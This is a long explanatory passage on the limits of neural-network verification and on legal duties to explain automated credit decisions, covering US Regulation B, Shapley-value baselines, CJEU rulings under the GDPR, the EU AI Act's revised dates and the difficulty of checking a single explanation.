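### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

The second obstacle is the lack of specifications, which faster verifiers would not remove. ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away" as a condition on one number. A self-driving car's camera supplies millions of brightness values, and nobody can write "the image contains a pedestrian" as an exact condition on them. Such a condition would itself be a program that recognises pedestrians, so the network would be unnecessary.

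Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take one image that a person has labelled and use a verifier to prove that the network's answer stays the same when every brightness value can change by a small amount. A typical limit is 1/255, or one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are about 10^1,465 possible images, which is too many to test individually, even though they would all look the same to a person.

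The proof doesn't cover an image of the same pedestrian one step further to the left, because that step changes many pixels by much more than the proof allows. It also doesn't show that the original answer was right, since a network can be robust and still overlook the pedestrian in every image the proof covers.

Training a network to provide even this limited guarantee reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With allowed changes of two steps, the more accurate of two networks classified 85% of unaltered test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 60% of all test images. With eight steps, the figures were 58% and 35%. Networks trained without this aim have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years. A rule requiring provable robustness would therefore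 lead to more mistakes on ordinary images in return for protection against tiny alterations.

Some researchers make physical quantities the inputs again by adding a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, the inputs are the distance to a car and four numbers that control the surroundings. The generator draws the scene, the first network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. This specification makes sense to an engineer, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and a real camera may record others.

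Another benchmark calculates how an image changes when a robot's camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of 100 problems, but the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards.

Text raises the same difficulty. The competition's sentence classifier includes a network meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded every question in several ways and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the results. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

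Over all 1,080 problems, which also include medical questions, the best tools proved 418 properties and found violations of 662. Neither result is exactly what a regulator wants to know. A violation may lie at a point that matches no real sentence, and a proof covers only the inside of the box, which may exclude a wording that nobody thought of. The proof also does not cover the much larger language model that produced the numbers.

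Verification is thus most useful to a regulator when a network is small and its inputs are measurements with a clear meaning. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark whose network estimates how much life an aircraft part has left, and seven tools settled all 62 of its problems. Some of the properties tested require the estimate to stay within a set range for given sensor readings. Such proofs could support the approval of machine learning in aviation, but the runway-recognition networks that manufacturers also want would still lack a specification.

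### Explanations with a proof

A verifier can also produce explanations of single outputs that are certain to be faithful in one respect. Suppose an ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn, and an investigator wants to know which inputs were responsible. The investigator first uses the verifier to check whether any other intruder speed could have changed the advice, with the remaining four inputs fixed. If none could, the investigator drops the speed from the explanation and tests whether the heading can also vary without changing the advice. An input stays in the explanation if letting it vary could change the advice.

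After five such checks, the explanation might be that the intruder's distance and direction were enough to determine the advice, whatever its heading and both aircraft's speeds. Researchers call this an abductive explanation. It avoids Rudin's objection to explanations that match a black box only 90% of the time, because the verifier has proved that the advice is the same in every case the explanation covers. Removing any input from the explanation would break that guarantee.

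The result can depend on the order of the checks. If two inputs carry similar information, either may be enough without the other, and the explanation leaves out whichever one the investigator tests first. A company that had to justify a decision could try different orders and present the explanation it liked best. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the order or asking for several explanations.

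Computing time grows with the number of inputs. If each check took the competition's limit of 116 seconds, an ACAS Xu explanation would take less than ten minutes, which is fast enough for an accident investigation but not for a pilot. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels needs 1,024 checks, or about 28 hours at 100 seconds each. Those checks are also harder than the usual robustness problems, because each released pixel can take any colour. When a check runs out of time, the investigator has to keep the pixel in the explanation, which is then still sufficient but longer than necessary.

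Global explanations are harder still. Programs that extract general rules from networks have existed for about 30 years, but Wurm notes that many rely on randomness and approximation, so nobody can assume their rules are true. A verifier could check each rule, but in the worst case this is as hard as the verification problems above. Wurm also shows that it is at least as hard to decide whether a set of rules contradicts itself or determines the output for every input.

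For images, even an explanation that has been proved correct may not help much. It might list 300 pixels whose values guarantee the answer "pedestrian". An engineer could see whether those pixels lie on the person or on the road behind, which would reveal some errors, but couldn't tell from the list what the network had detected in them.

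## Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

In 1976, Congress required lenders to give refused credit applicants specific reasons. It added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, a federal rule, contains the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets it.

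### What a refusal notice must contain

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant scored too low or failed to meet its internal standards. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of Regulation B, says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

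The notice can still be very short. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. An applicant therefore gets a local explanation that names the main inputs but leaves out the formula, the weight of each input and how much would have to change for approval.

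According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination, since lenders would know they had to explain a refusal. It also wanted applicants to learn the reasons so they could improve their credit, or correct a mistake if the lender relied on wrong information. Fowler wanted explanations from Avis for much the same purposes.

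### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant gets 42. She lost points on several factors, so the lender needs a method for deciding which were the principal reasons for the refusal.

Under the CFPB's comment, a lender can choose the reasons for a refusal in two ways. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

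| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 15 | 18 | 30 |
| Card balances | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Time in current job | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 42 | 61 | 77 |

The applicant's largest shortfalls are in card balances (10 points) and length of credit history (7) when she is compared with applicants who just passed, but in missed payments (15) and card balances (12) when she is compared with all applicants. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore accurately and legally either mention her missed payments or leave them out, depending on which comparison it uses.

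The difference arises because missed payments make her unusual among all applicants, but most people who were barely approved have missed payments too. Comparing her with those people is more useful if she wants to know what to change.

### Shapley values for a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model may not give separate points for each factor, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Lenders often deal with this by calculating Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation fairly among the participants. SHAP, a widely used program, applies the same method to divide a model's output among its inputs.

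Suppose a model predicts the risk that a borrower will default, using only two facts:

| | Low card balances | High card balances |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 4% | 10% |
| Missed payment | 12% | 30% |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%. An applicant with a missed payment and high balances has a risk of 30%, which is 26 percentage points more than someone with neither problem. To divide the 26 points between the two facts, start from the person with neither problem and add the facts one at a time, in both possible orders:

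`missed payment first: 12 − 4 = 8, then balances: 30 − 12 = 18`
`balances first: 10 − 4 = 6, then missed payment: 30 − 10 = 20`

The Shapley value of each fact is its average contribution over the two orders:

`missed payment = (8 + 20) / 2 = 14`
`balances = (18 + 6) / 2 = 12`

The values add up to 26, so they account for the whole difference, and the missed payment comes first in the notice. But this result depends on the baseline, which is the person or group the lender compares the applicant to.

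| Baseline | Baseline risk | Missed payment | Card balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither problem | 4% | 14 | 12 |
| Someone with only a missed payment | 12% | 0 | 18 |
| Someone with only high balances | 10% | 20 | 0 |

The second baseline is the approved borrower closest to the 15% limit. The applicant's balances explain the entire difference between her and that borrower, and her missed payment explains none of it. Lenders can also average the values over many past applicants. If 70% of them had neither problem and each of the other three combinations made up 10%, the missed payment would get 11.8 points and the balances 10.2.

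Choosing a baseline is therefore much the same problem for a black box as for a scorecard. If a model only adds up points, an applicant's Shapley values measured against a group are exactly the differences between the applicant's points and the group's average points on each factor. Regulation B doesn't require any one method, and its comment accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. A lender with a complex model can argue that its baseline meets this test, but a regulator that wanted comparable notices would have to choose the baseline itself.

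The way a lender defines its factors also affects which reasons it reports. Suppose another model starts from a risk of 4% and adds 12 percentage points for a missed payment, 9 for a high card balance last month and 9 for a high average balance over the year. For an applicant with all three, the missed payment is the largest single reason, even though card balances add 18 points in total. With hundreds of overlapping inputs, a lender could split an important reason into pieces so small that none appears in the notice.

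Shapley values also give applicants little guidance on how to get approved. In the two-fact example, removing either problem would bring the applicant's risk below 15%. She can pay down her balances in a few months, but a missed payment can stay on her credit report for years. A notice that ranks the missed payment first is therefore less useful to her than one that ranks her balances first.

Computing the values exactly can be impractical. With 500 inputs, there are about 10^150 combinations to consider. A fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees, but for many others the software estimates the values from a sample. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of such approximations, and that this may be impossible for some models. Confirming that the estimates are close to the exact values doesn't show that the lender chose the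 right baseline.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

Lenders were using AI long before these circulars. Barr (2025), a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, notes that one of his predecessors mentioned it in a 1997 speech on consumer lending. The 2022 circular addressed models that had since become too complex for lenders to explain. It said that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding its own model is no defence.

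The CFPB publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that ticking the closest reason is not enough if that reason is inaccurate. If an algorithm refuses someone because of his profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice might have to name the type of shop or goods.

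These examples can discourage lenders from using unusual data. A lender may be willing to score a customer by the shops she visits but unwilling to tell her so. The duty to give reasons can then deter the practice even though no rule forbids it. Congress intended this effect, among others.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This had limited legal effect, because the circulars were statements of policy that could not create duties, and they relied on wording in the Act, Regulation B and the official comment, all of which remain in force. A lender still has to give accurate reasons, and nothing in those texts exempts complex models. But the bureau no longer has a current statement that a lender must give up a model it can't explain. State officials and other federal regulators can also enforce the Act, so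 lenders can't safely assume that using such a model is now allowed.

### Other rules on lenders' models

Barr returned to the subject in Milan on 16 November 2026, saying that developers struggle to make AI models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He also called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces bias in consumer lending. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. A lender that got such a record in a consumer report must also tell a refused applicant which company supplied the report. The lender must still give reasons, because the supplier's name doesn't reveal what in the report counted against the applicant.

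Bank regulators also supervise models through guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Under guidance from 2011, banks had people independent of the developers check whether a model's design made sense, then compared its predictions with what happened. Federal regulators changed this guidance in 2026, and PYMNTS reports that one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. This supervision resembles Kroll's proposal to ask why people judged a system fit for its purpose. It can uncover a bad model, but it doesn't give a refused applicant an explanation.

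Colorado went further towards individual rights with a 2024 AI law that covered lending and other important decisions, such as hiring. It would have required a company to tell people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how far an AI system contributed, and what kinds of data it used. People could also have corrected wrong data and appealed the decision, with human review where feasible. Legislators later amended the law, and the amended version applies from January 2027.

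Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline focuses on the institutions, which must keep track of their models, including AI, rate each one's risk and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. It does not rule out black-box models if the controls are good enough, whereas European courts have treated credit scoring as a matter of the individual's right to an explanation.

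### When full transparency is worth its cost

A regulator could avoid the problems of post-hoc explanations by allowing only models simple enough to understand completely. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when this policy would be good. In their model, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also has another aim, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or better predictions for a recession.

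The regulator cannot understand the lender's whole model, so it sees only an explanation, a simple linear formula that approximates the lender's scores using a few chosen inputs. The regulator can either require the lender to use a simple formula as its actual model, or let the lender use a complex model whose explanation must match numbers that the regulator sets. Under the second policy, the lender complies with the regulator on the part of the model that the explanation shows and chooses the rest freely.

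Let L be the score that the lender would prefer for each borrower and R the one that the regulator would prefer. The regulator should allow the complex model if

`average of (L − R − E)² < average of (R − S)²`

where E is the linear formula, using the explanation's inputs, that comes closest to L − R, and S is the simple model that comes closest to R. The left side measures the disagreement that the explanation fails to reveal. The right side measures what the regulator itself would lose by insisting on a simple model.

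Suppose a lender scores borrowers on two unrelated facts, whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. The lender and the regulator agree on how to score past defaults. For a home credit line, the lender wants to add 5 points to the predicted chance of repayment, but the regulator would add only 3 because it worries that such borrowers will struggle in a recession. An explanation based on past defaults would not reveal this disagreement.

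If the regulator would add 3 points for the credit line and the full model adds 5, the full model is off by 2. A simple model based only on past defaults adds nothing, so it is off by 3, and the full model is better for the regulator. But if the regulator would add only 1 point, the full model is off by 4 and the simple model by 1, so the simple model is better.

The regulator does better still by asking for an explanation based on the home credit line. It can then set that number itself, and it has no reason to interfere with past defaults. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer because it concentrates on the inputs where the regulator and the lender disagree. Most explanation software instead aims to summarise as much of the model as possible. In the example, a general explainer might be based on past defaults, because they account for more of the variation in scores, and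 would then omit the home credit line, which is the only input the regulator needs to see.

If the lender and the regulator agree on how likely each borrower is to repay and differ only in which borrowers they care about most, the theory supports letting the lender choose its own model. The most accurate prediction for each borrower suits them both. A simple model creates a conflict because the lender must choose which borrowers to predict less accurately.

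These results assume that the regulator knows the relevant facts about borrowers as well as the lender does, and knows where its aims conflict with the lender's. A regulator that doesn't suspect a problem with the home credit line has no reason to ask about it.

### The test on credit-card borrowers

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the files to train models that predicted whether a borrower would default within two years, and the rest to measure the results. The complex model was a set of boosted trees, in which each decision tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. It used 518 features, while the simple model was a linear formula with five.

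None of the models used race. The researchers estimated it from names and addresses so they could measure the gap between minority applicants and others. They assumed the lender would approve anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

| Model | Approval gap, in points | Gap in average predicted repayment, in points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
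| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | Near 0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

Each explainer used five features. The general one included the percentage of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue. Without regulation, the lender's model associated a 10-point rise in this percentage with a 2.6-point rise in default risk. The regulator allowed only 1.4 points, which helped groups whose members had more late payments on record. The targeted explainer used the features that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority, such as the average limit on the borrower's credit cards.

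With the targeted explainer, the complex model predicted better than either simple model and had a smaller approval gap. *Unpacking the Black Box* states in its introduction that a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point. In the detailed results, however, 1.0 point is the gap that remains when the regulator chooses the simple model, so simplicity reduced the gap more than the introduction suggests.

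The targeted explainer lost more than half of the complex model's advantage in accuracy over the lender's simple model. Its near-zero approval gap applies only to the 85% cutoff. Predicted repayment still differed by 4.0 points on average, slightly more than with the regulator's simple model, so the gap could return if a lender used another cutoff or charged riskier borrowers more.

A second test concerned a regulator that cares about losses in a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. In good times, the unrestricted complex model approved 53% of the people who would default and 90% of those who would repay. The lender's simple model approved 63% of those who would default and 88% of those who would repay.

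Suppose 150 of every 1,000 applicants would default. The simple model would then approve about 15 more people who default and 12 fewer who repay. If a default costs the lender $5,000 and a customer who repays earns it $500, requiring the simple model would cost about $80,000 per 1,000 applicants. Other borrowers would pay some of that through higher interest rates.

Complex models with explainers also predicted better in the recession than the regulator's own simple model. Blattner and colleagues conclude that both the lender and the regulator prefer them, but the lender's preference depends on the alternative. When the recession is given a weight of 20% in the lender's aims, as in the study, the average error is 0.131 under the targeted explainer, 0.142 under the regulator's simple model and 0.123 under the simple model that the lender would choose for itself. A lender would therefore accept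 the targeted explainer to avoid the regulator's simple model, but would prefer a simple model of its own choosing to either.

The targeted explainer is also an explanation for regulators, because it describes how a model treats groups, while a refused applicant needs to know about one decision. Even if every refusal notice from the unrestricted model were accurate, the 4.5-point gap would remain, as one would expect from Kroll's argument about individual explanations.

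### Rudin and the FICO challenge

Credit scoring offered a direct test of Rudin's view that interpretable models can usually match black boxes on data in tables. In 2018 FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit scores, and several universities held a competition. FICO supplied anonymous records of about 10,000 applicants for credit lines secured on their homes, with 23 features for each. Entrants had to predict who would fail to repay within two years, and the organisers expected them to build a black box and then explain it.

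Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead. It groups related features, calculates a risk score for each group and combines these scores into a final one, so a person can follow how each fact changes the result. They found that the accuracy of the best black boxes and the best interpretable models differed by less than 1%, which was within the margin of error. FICO gave the entry a special award.

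This result weakens Blattner and colleagues' case against simple models, because they tested only a five-feature linear formula. Rudin's model used more features and allowed nonlinear effects. For example, the first missed payment could matter more than the fifth. A similar model might have come much closer to the boosted trees on the 2012 credit-card data.

But the FICO result may not carry over to that data. FICO's experts had already condensed each credit file into 23 features, one of which was a risk score that combined other information. Some of the complexity was therefore in how the inputs were calculated, which an explanation of the interpretable model did not have to cover. With 518 features and more than 200,000 borrowers, a complex model has more chances to find patterns that a short formula misses.

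Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a larger difference in accuracy on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing would score 0.5. A logistic regression, a standard interpretable method, scored 0.734, and a neural network scored 0.792.

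The neural network also treated a disadvantaged group worse. The group's approval rate was 67% of the comparison group's under the logistic regression and 58% under the network. Training a model to hide group membership raised this ratio to 84% with an AUC of 0.765, better than the logistic regression on both measures. This supports Blattner and colleagues, but logistic regression is again not the strongest interpretable model that Rudin could offer.

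Rudin is right wherever a lender can build an interpretable model that performs as well as its black box. The lender loses nothing by using the interpretable model. The lender can read the reasons for each refusal directly from the model, and its staff can notice mistakes nobody thought to look for. The lender still has to choose a baseline for the notice, as the scorecard example shows.

Blattner and colleagues are right when a complex model predicts substantially better than the best interpretable one and the regulator knows which harm it wants to prevent. Banning the complex model would then lead to more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. A targeted check can reduce the harm with fewer of these errors.

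Nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a lender, but the lender can find out by training both kinds of model on its own data. A regulator could require that comparison before approving a black box, and have independent reviewers confirm that the lender seriously tried to build the interpretable model. For a bank that already trains and validates its own models, the extra work would be a small burden compared with a general ban.

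## The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to ask how an automated decision about them was made, such as a decision on a loan, a job or a phone contract. The GDPR has applied since 2018.

The GDPR does not plainly state a right to an explanation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that academics argued for six years over whether these words created such a right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of that argument in two cases about credit scores.

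### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

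Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If SCHUFA had made no decision, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores.

The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused nearly everyone whose score was too low. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give her view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The ruling may not apply to a lender whose staff actually weigh the score against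 other evidence.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the rating. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

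The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency's account also appeared to be false, because the score it had sent CK showed very good credit standing. The expert therefore wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the account.

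The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. If CK's real assessment differed from the one the agency sent her, it must explain the difference too.

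The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. It had framed the question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation", but omitted "exhaustive" from its answer. Companies can therefore meet the duty even when their model has no explanation that is both complete and short.

Austrian law generally let companies refuse access to information if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which examines it, weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

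The CJEU only interprets the law, so the dispute went back to Vienna, more than five years after CK had first won. Few people would pursue a case for that long over €120 a year. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment, and pressure on a whole industry can help customers who would never sue.

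### Two notices for the same refusal

Suppose an agency's neural network uses 20 facts to give an applicant a score of 41 out of 100, and the phone company refuses anyone below 50. The agency can find out what would have changed the result by running the network again with one fact altered:

| Fact changed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | Refused |
| Unpaid €84 bill removed from her record | 63 | Accepted |
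| The same bill marked as paid late | 49 | Refused |
| Two years at her address instead of five months | 52 | Accepted |
| Aged 40 instead of 24 | 47 | Refused |

The following notice should satisfy the CJEU:

> We gave your phone company a score of 41 out of 100 for you, and it refuses anyone who scores below 50. A computer model calculated your score from 20 facts, which we list overleaf with their sources. We built the model from the records of past customers, and it estimates how likely you are to pay your bills. Our records show that you have not paid a bill of €84. Without that bill, you would have scored 63 and passed. If you pay it now, your score will rise to 49, which is still too low. You have lived at your address for five months. After two years there, with everything else the same, you would have scored 52 and passed. Your age also lowered your score, but a 40-year-old with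 the same record would have failed too. If a fact is wrong, or we have missed something important, you can write to us, and a member of staff who can change the result will review your case.

This one would not:

> Your score is 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·max(0, B·max(0, Ax + a) + b) + c. The attached file contains all 12,301 values of A, a, B, b, w and c.

The second notice is complete and exact enough for an expert to reproduce the score, but it fails because the applicant cannot understand it. "Equal weighting" also fails, because CK could understand the words but not how they led to her score.

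### Whether a complex model can comply

To write the first notice, the agency only had to rerun the network with different facts, without understanding its 12,301 numbers. This works for any model, however complex. If each of the 20 facts has ten possible alternatives, there are 200 ways to change one fact and 19,000 ways to change two. At a thousand runs a second, a computer can try all of these in about 20 seconds. Trying every combination would take about 21 billion years and produce more results than any applicant could read.

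Stating the "principles actually applied" is harder. The agency can say what it trained the network to predict, which facts the network uses and how changing them affects the score. It can't say why five months at an address lowers the score so much, because no person chose the amount. The CJEU left national courts to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough, and a strict court could ask for more. But under the CJEU's own suggestion, a credit agency can keep its complex model and comply with little computation.

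The agency also chooses which changes to report, so it could mention the address and leave out the bill, even though the bill matters more. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the agency to report every change to a single fact that would reverse the result, up to some limit, starting with facts the person can correct or alter.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including credit-scoring systems. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the deployer.

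| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must provide | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Data user informs the person, without being asked | The logic and consequences of automated decisions | 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Data user informs the person, on request | The same, plus the person's data | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs the deployer | Purpose, abilities, limits and how to interpret outputs | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
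| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer informs the affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, without requiring that the system act alone. It could therefore help an applicant whose lender had an employee make the final decision.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, explains that the high-risk duties for Annex III systems moved back 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and the organisations that assess systems were not ready. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, adds that systems already in use by the new date generally become subject to these duties only if their design changes significantly. An agency could therefore use an old scoring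 system for years without Article 13 applying to it.

The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 13, and leaves the general starting date at 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside those sections, so it formally already applies. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027. The GDPR duties apply in the meantime.

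In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul assess ten explanation methods against these duties. They read Article 86 as requiring a short, faithful and stable explanation of a single decision, where "stable" means that similar cases get similar explanations. They read Articles 13 and 14 as requiring reasonably complete information, which need not be short. They rate each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and average the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

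For Article 86, Shapley values scored highest at 0.80, while LIME scores 0.40 by the same scoring formula. LIME makes many small changes to the facts of a case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them. DiCE, a program that searches for small changes that would reverse a decision, received the lowest mark for stability because it can give different results each time it runs. This instability is a practical problem for the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, but it can be avoided by changing one fact at a time and trying every such change in a fixed order.

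The scores are a rough guide at best. A method called Anchors came second for Article 86 because its other marks raised its average, even though it received the lowest possible mark for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory. The marks are expert opinions, which began as a draft by ChatGPT that the experts revised. Sovrano and colleagues also warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

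### Why nobody can check a single explanation

A clear, concise notice can still be false. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives a different reason. The paper proves that a person who receives one explanation from a remote service cannot tell whether that explanation is honest.

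An agency that secretly fails everyone over 60 could give applicants a false explanation. For example, it could tell a 62-year-old who has lived at her address for five months that it fails anyone with less than six months at an address. She can confirm that she has lived there for five months and that she failed, but both facts fit the invented rule, so she has no way to detect the lie.

The agency can always find such a rule, even if it has to resort to "fail people with exactly these permitted facts and pass everyone else." Half of all possible rules that ignore age would fit her case, because every rule that passes her has an exact opposite that fails her.

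To expose the agency, she would need to find someone who matches her in every permitted fact but is younger and passed. One such pair proves that the agency uses something it has not admitted, though failing to find one does not prove that the agency is honest.

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how hard the search could be on a standard dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk and treated four of the 24 features as forbidden reasons: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature), age, and being a foreigner. When they replaced all four with another real customer's values, the prediction changed in 4.25% of tests. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

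If each test exposes the hidden reason with probability r, the number of tests needed for a 99% chance of success is

`n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − r)`

This gives about 107 tests for all four features and about 1,700 for sex and marital status alone. (Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 and 2,555, more than their measured rates imply.) An applicant cannot apply hundreds of times under invented identities, and a company can block anyone who tries.

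### Access for courts and auditors

An auditor with a copy of the model can run 1,700 tests in seconds. Le Merrer and Trédan's proof applies only to people who can only query a service from outside, so it is a reason to give someone internal access. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, and the CJEU's treatment of trade secrets gives courts a similar role.

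The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores was a way to look for contradictions like the younger applicant who passed. Since the list would contain other people's personal data, the CJEU would require the agency to give it to the authority or court first. But real people rarely match in every permitted fact, so running the model is a better test. A court can check CK's score with one run, and each "what would have changed" statement with one more run.

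The court also has to know that the model it received is the version that made the decision. A company could show inspectors one model and use another for customers. It should therefore have to record the model version and the inputs for every decision, as Kroll and colleagues recommend for making software reproducible. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest developing cryptographic methods that would let users verify explanations remotely, or systems that let users pool the explanations they receive and look for contradictions.

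### Explanations that cannot show a mistake

An honest explanation may still not help someone who believes a decision was wrong. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a person who challenges an explanation from LIME or SHAP is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but the statements in the first notice above came from running the actual model. The paper also treats unstable explanations as unavoidable for all such methods, but exact Shapley values stay the same for the same model, applicant and baseline.

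A stronger criticism comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish the decision that the facts justify from the one that the company makes:

`justified decision: accept if p(x) > τ`
`actual decision: accept if p̂(x̃) > τ`

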